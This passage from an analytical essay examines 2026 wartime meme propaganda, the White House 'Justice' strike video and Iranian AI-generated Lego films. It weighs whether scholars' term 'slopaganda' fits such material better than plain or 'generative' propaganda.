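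Ukraine has come closer than either. In 2022 its defence ministry posted footage of explosions at a Russian air base in occupied Crimea, set to Bananarama's "Cruel Summer", as a mock warning to Russian holidaymakers. It later let drone units earn points for filmed hits and exchange the points for equipment. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, so many people who disliked the American videos may have found its jokes easier to forgive.

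The nearest American precedent came from Trump himself. In June 2025, eight months before the Justice video, he used the song "Bomb Iran" as the soundtrack to a video celebrating the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Vince Vance & the Valiants recorded the song in 1980, while Iran was holding American diplomats hostage, as a parody of "Barbara Ann", which the Beach Boys had made famous. France's Emmanuel Macron and Britain's Keir Starmer also posted military clips set to music in 2026, so music alone doesn't set the White House apart from its allies.

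Axios's claim holds only in a narrower form. The videos used combat recordings that the military had already released, not live footage, and the 1991 briefings also reached millions of people. But this does seem to be the first time an American government has put a game's scores on footage of its own strikes during the war. The *Call of Duty* and *Wii Sports* videos do this. The Justice video barely does, since the only verdict it takes from a game is the "Flawless Victory" at the end.

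### What Cull and Stahl think has changed

Nick Cull, a historian of propaganda at the University of Southern California, describes the change better in Vox's *When war becomes a meme* (2026). He says earlier presidents told the public what sort of peace they were fighting for. Woodrow Wilson had his Fourteen Points in the First World War, Franklin Roosevelt his four freedoms on the eve of the Second, and George H. W. Bush a new international order before the Gulf War. There was always a "chaotic, violent kind of message" around American wars too, and Cull's example is "Bomb Iran", which a novelty band released in 1980. In 2025 and 2026 the president and his staff put out that sort of message themselves, and the Justice video offered no vision of peace alongside it.

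Cull says the three aims of war propaganda are to rally a country's own people, win over allies and demoralise the enemy. The Justice video fits the last two poorly. An Iranian commander under bombardment already knew that American bombs work, and most Iranians soon had no internet on which to watch the video. As for allies, Cull thinks the main beneficiary was China, whose leaders looked like "the adults in the diplomatic room just by doing nothing". He made this prediction in the war's first month and offered no polling to support it.

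Even the first aim fits only in part. Like the experts who spoke to Reuters, Cull thinks the videos were for young men. He adds that young men also made them, in a visual language that other Americans wouldn't understand. A government at war usually wants as much public support as possible, so aiming at one group would be a more striking break with the past than using SpongeBob.

Roger Stahl is more interested in what the pictures leave out. He told Landers that the videos combine fantasy material, which tells viewers how to see the strikes, with a gun-camera view that sanitises them. "There are no schoolchildren to be incinerated," he said. Schwarzkopf's audience had already seen the sanitised view in 1991, so only the fantasy material is new.

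Emma Briant, an information warfare expert, similarly told Humber Et Cetera, a Canadian student newspaper, that such videos adopt the killer's point of view and reduce human life to "exploding dehumanized targets: trucks, buildings, not people". Plain military footage does that too, so removing the film clips would not show viewers the people being bombed. The clips give viewers many characters to identify with, but only on the attacking side, since nearly every face in the Justice video belongs to a film star or a cartoon character.

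Stahl's other suggestion, that the administration wanted to distract people from the war's costs, implies some planning. But in July he told Axios that Trump was "shooting from the hip" in his later posts about strikes instead of following a normal public relations playbook, and that posting was "the only hand that he has to play" as the war dragged on. Stahl hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because those remarks were about Trump's own assorted posts, whereas staff edited the March montages. Still, improvisation would also explain much about the montages, including a *Grand Theft Auto* joke that casts the viewer as the loser.

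### Novelty and attention

Emerson Brooking, of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, thinks both governments wanted attention, which he calls "the most important, valuable currency" in Axios' article on the meme war. He says novelty attracts attention, and familiar images can reach people who have no interest in politics and would otherwise scroll past anything about a war. On his account, this explains the White House's game clips and the Iranians' Lego imagery equally well, whether or not anyone used AI. He believes the Iranian makers first chose Lego because it was an easy way to make their point and only later adopted it as a consistent style.

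Brooking's point is compatible with Cull's view that the references shut most people out, because Brooking is explaining why people watch the video and Cull is explaining why few of them like it. Plenty of people can recognise Iron Man and stop scrolling without sharing the sense of humour that makes the rest of the video enjoyable. The White House got roughly this result, with a wide audience and narrow approval.

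Novelty also attracts journalists. Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the international press covered Explosive Media's videos as much for their novelty as for their part in Iran's information campaign, and that the coverage almost certainly brought them more attention. The same must be true of the Justice video, which many readers will have come across in an article condemning it. This effect weakens with repetition, since a second toy Trump is less surprising than the first, and editors had less reason to write about another White House video once it had set a dozen strikes to music.

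Carl Miller, co-founder of the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media, told RTÉ that beneath the apparent silliness is "a whole new way of thinking" about how to craft and spread information. Given the history of wartime cartoons, that is easier to accept about how information is spread than about how it is crafted, where it is hard to accept. 404 Media notes that America's enemies dropped pamphlets and cartoons on its troops in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, but the material rarely got back to the United States. Explosive Media could reach American phones directly.

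The strongest argument that the exchange was new concerns its use of generative AI. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) suggests that this may be the first conflict in which the technology has played a key role in the information war. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, goes much further and describes AI, social media formats and state-directed memes as parts of a "coherent, real-time information warfare doctrine". That coherence is doubtful, because people outside Iran know so little about who directs the studios and embassies. Neither claim applies much to the Justice video, since its editors could have made it with twenty-year-old software.

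### Testing the definition of slopaganda

In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. In slides for a May 2026 talk, they widened "beliefs" to "beliefs and other attitudes". They say slopaganda differs from older propaganda in scale (how much people can produce), speed (how quickly they can spread it) and scope (the size of the audience, according to the slides). Repetition also matters, because a message people see repeatedly can stick even if they never stop to consider it.

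The Justice video doesn't meet the definition of slopaganda because its editors cut together existing clips rather than generating them with AI. It is political, and it reached a large audience, with 64 million views. The White House also repeated the same kind of joke in about a dozen hand-edited companion videos over two weeks, but that is a small quantity. The 2025 paper illustrates scale with News Corp Australia, which was using AI to produce about 3,000 local news stories a week.

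New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes "Khamenei again", a Lego-style film that makes a good comparison. In the film, which lasts two minutes and 40 seconds, a toy Trump throws dice in a casino, drifts on a warship above a graveyard of sunken American ships and sinks into a pile of Epstein files, while a rapper tells him he crossed the ocean "just to find your grave". A gravestone shows his name and the dates 1946–2026. The film is AI-generated and plainly political, so it meets the criteria for slopaganda that are easiest to apply.

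The film fits the idea of slopaganda less well on scale. Explosive Media takes about a day to make a two-minute film, which is very fast for animation but slow compared with 3,000 stories a week. The film also isn't tailored to its viewers, since everyone who watched "Khamenei again" saw the same toy. Klincewicz told Kaddaoui, in *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, that AI makes such tailoring possible, so that a poster about Napoleon could change depending on whether the viewer was Catholic or Orthodox.

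*Slopaganda* also excludes one-off AI posts that depend on a huge audience. This would have ruled out the Justice video even if it had been AI-generated, unless the companion videos counted as part of the same campaign. The exclusion also creates a problem for the authors, because Alfano and Klincewicz later gave Trump's video of himself dumping excrement on protesters as an example of slopaganda, though it was a single post by a man with an enormous following.

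"Unwanted" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Millions of people chose to share the Lego films, and Malcolm Davis, the student who had campaigned for Trump, was happy to see the White House's memes. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, studied 516 Reddit posts and comments about AI slop from January 2023 to October 2025. Users complained about distorted bodies, misspelt signs and stories that made no sense, but some enjoyed the material or defended certain AI videos as too good to be slop. Li and Banks therefore call slop "audience-contested". If they are right, whether a Lego film is unwanted depends on who is watching it.

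Kommers and colleagues gave another definition of slop in their 2025 paper *Why Slop Matters*, listing three typical features. Slop looks competent but has little substance or communicative intent, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it can be mass-produced for a large audience. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, found that the paper's main example doesn't fit this definition. Kommers and colleagues imagined a child using AI to make a video of his father dancing in his underwear. The child is making a particular joke for himself or a sibling, so the video has communicative intent, and nobody is mass-producing it.

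The same objection applies to Iran's films. "Khamenei again" has a clear message, and its makers had to write a rap. Propaganda always has an intent, so if slop by definition has none, "slopaganda" is nearly a contradiction. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard avoid this by defining slop as unwanted instead of meaningless, but then they have to explain who doesn't want it.

The word "slopaganda" fits duller material much better. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) applies it to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads false or slanted news largely through a network of imitation news websites called CopyCop. The study compares the sites' articles with the mainstream press for vague wording, opinion presented as fact and missing sources. It then looks for signs of AI, such as repetitive text and leftover instructions to the software. The articles would hardly interest a television audience,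 but they fit the definition because there are a great many of them and readers didn't ask for AI versions of the news. Much of the fake footage that Cyabra counted in the first week of the Iran war would fit for the same reasons.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Alfano and Klincewicz nevertheless start with the White House in their best-known article about the war. They wrote it for The Conversation in April 2026, and BOOM reprinted it as *Lego To Deepfakes* (2026). The first sentence describes a video that mixes footage of real American attacks with clips from films, television, games and anime, which is evidently the Justice video. They then describe old war footage, AI-generated attacks and the Lego films, and write, "Welcome to the brave new world of slopaganda." They never say that the White House used AI, even though a few lines later they again reserve the word "slopaganda"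 for AI-generated material.

The article makes more sense as an account of how the videos affect people. The authors' definition of propaganda includes attempts to manipulate "emotions, attention, memory" and other mental processes, as well as attempts to change beliefs. They point out that nobody thinks Trump can fly an F-16 and drop excrement from it, or that a plastic Trump is really plotting with a plastic Satan. The makers want viewers to associate Trump with Satan and the United States with evil. A fact-checker can do little about this, because there is no false statement to correct.

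According to the article, the material works best when it is striking and emotional, usually in a negative way, and reaches people who are half paying attention, for instance while scrolling. The connection grows stronger as they see the same pairing repeatedly. Klincewicz told Kaddaoui that this "reinforces associations we are not even conscious of believing". He and his co-authors also argue that information usually leaves a trace in memory even after it is corrected, which can affect how people understand what they learn next.

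People sometimes openly defend a false image on these grounds. The May slides quote Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member from Georgia, who had shared an AI-generated picture of a crying child after Hurricane Helene in 2024. "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," she wrote, because it was "emblematic" of what people were going through.

Association explains the Justice video rather well, because a viewer can connect an explosion with Superman's heroism before wondering what the target was. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, told Bangor Daily News that the White House's videos make the war seem controlled and winnable, and also like play. This doesn't require AI, and advertisers have tried to create the same effect for a century by putting cars beside beautiful people. The Justice video therefore belongs in the article as an example of association,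 even though it doesn't fit its definition of slopaganda.

One weakness of the explanation is that viewers bring their own associations. Cardinal Cupich saw the word "justice" next to an explosion and thought of dead schoolchildren. New Lines Magazine compares the videos to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already wish were true. It argues that people who share the Lego films don't necessarily think Iran is winning, but many hope it is and choose to believe it. If so, the films comfort people who already dislike Trump but have much less influence on anyone else. The magazine also says that AI's realism helps people suspend disbelief, which may be true of Trump's fighter jet but fits the Lego films poorly.

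These accounts differ on how a week of Lego films would affect people with no strong view of Trump. If repeated pairing creates new associations, they should think a little worse of him. If the films only confirm what viewers wish for, their opinion shouldn't change. Nobody has published a test of this for either side's videos.

In a third account, the material can work without changing anyone's opinion. Bortoș (2026), a sociological article also called *Slopaganda*, argues that it works more through saturation and exhaustion than through persuasion. People see so much of it that they lose track of context and give up trying to work out what is true. This could well describe a feed full of fake missile strikes, but it doesn't fit the Justice video well, because people remembered that video in enough detail to argue over individual clips.

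### Briant's objection and the cost of the wrong word

In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, Briant says that "slopaganda" is too weak a term for the Iranian films, which she considers powerful and "highly sophisticated". She is right that the best films are sophisticated. Klincewicz doesn't really disagree, since he told Kaddaoui that the material is "well designed by people who know what they are doing", and by his definition slop can be skilful. Most people, however, take "slop" to mean something careless, and the Cambridge Dictionary defines it as content of very low quality. Briant's claim that the films are powerful is harder to assess without a test of their effect on viewers.

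Other scholars have tried to classify the material more finely. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a workshop that Columbia University held on 5 March 2026, coincidentally the day of the Justice video. Participants couldn't agree on what slop was or whether the word should be an insult. The report warns that the word could change as "fake news" did, from a description of invented stories to an insult politicians used against their opponents. It also presents a scheme by Alexios Mantzarlis, of the publication The Indicator, that separates expressive slop, which is openly artificial, from deceptive slop, which might fool a casual viewer. "Khamenei again" is expressive, while a fake video of an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv is deceptive, and the two call for quite different responses from a platform.

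In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction before the war. Around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, they interviewed 72 people in the two places, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. Most of the fact-checkers and officials had expected deceptive deepfakes, but they mostly saw AI used without any attempt to hide it. Indian creators often deliberately made their pictures look like cartoons, partly to avoid legal trouble, and found that this didn't weaken the message. One consultant said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real".

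Daepp and colleagues sort portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They call an attack that is obviously AI-made a "deep roast", and a toy Trump covered in sweat is a very good example. Their term for the whole field, "generative propaganda", describes how people made the material without implying that it is bad or unwanted. It seems a more accurate label for the Iranian films than "slopaganda", though it is less memorable.

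Plain "propaganda" is enough to describe the Justice video, and neither of the other terms suits it. Klincewicz and his co-authors warn in their slides that wrongly thinking something is slop may damage trust as much as the opposite mistake. Calling the Justice video slopaganda invites doubt about real strikes.
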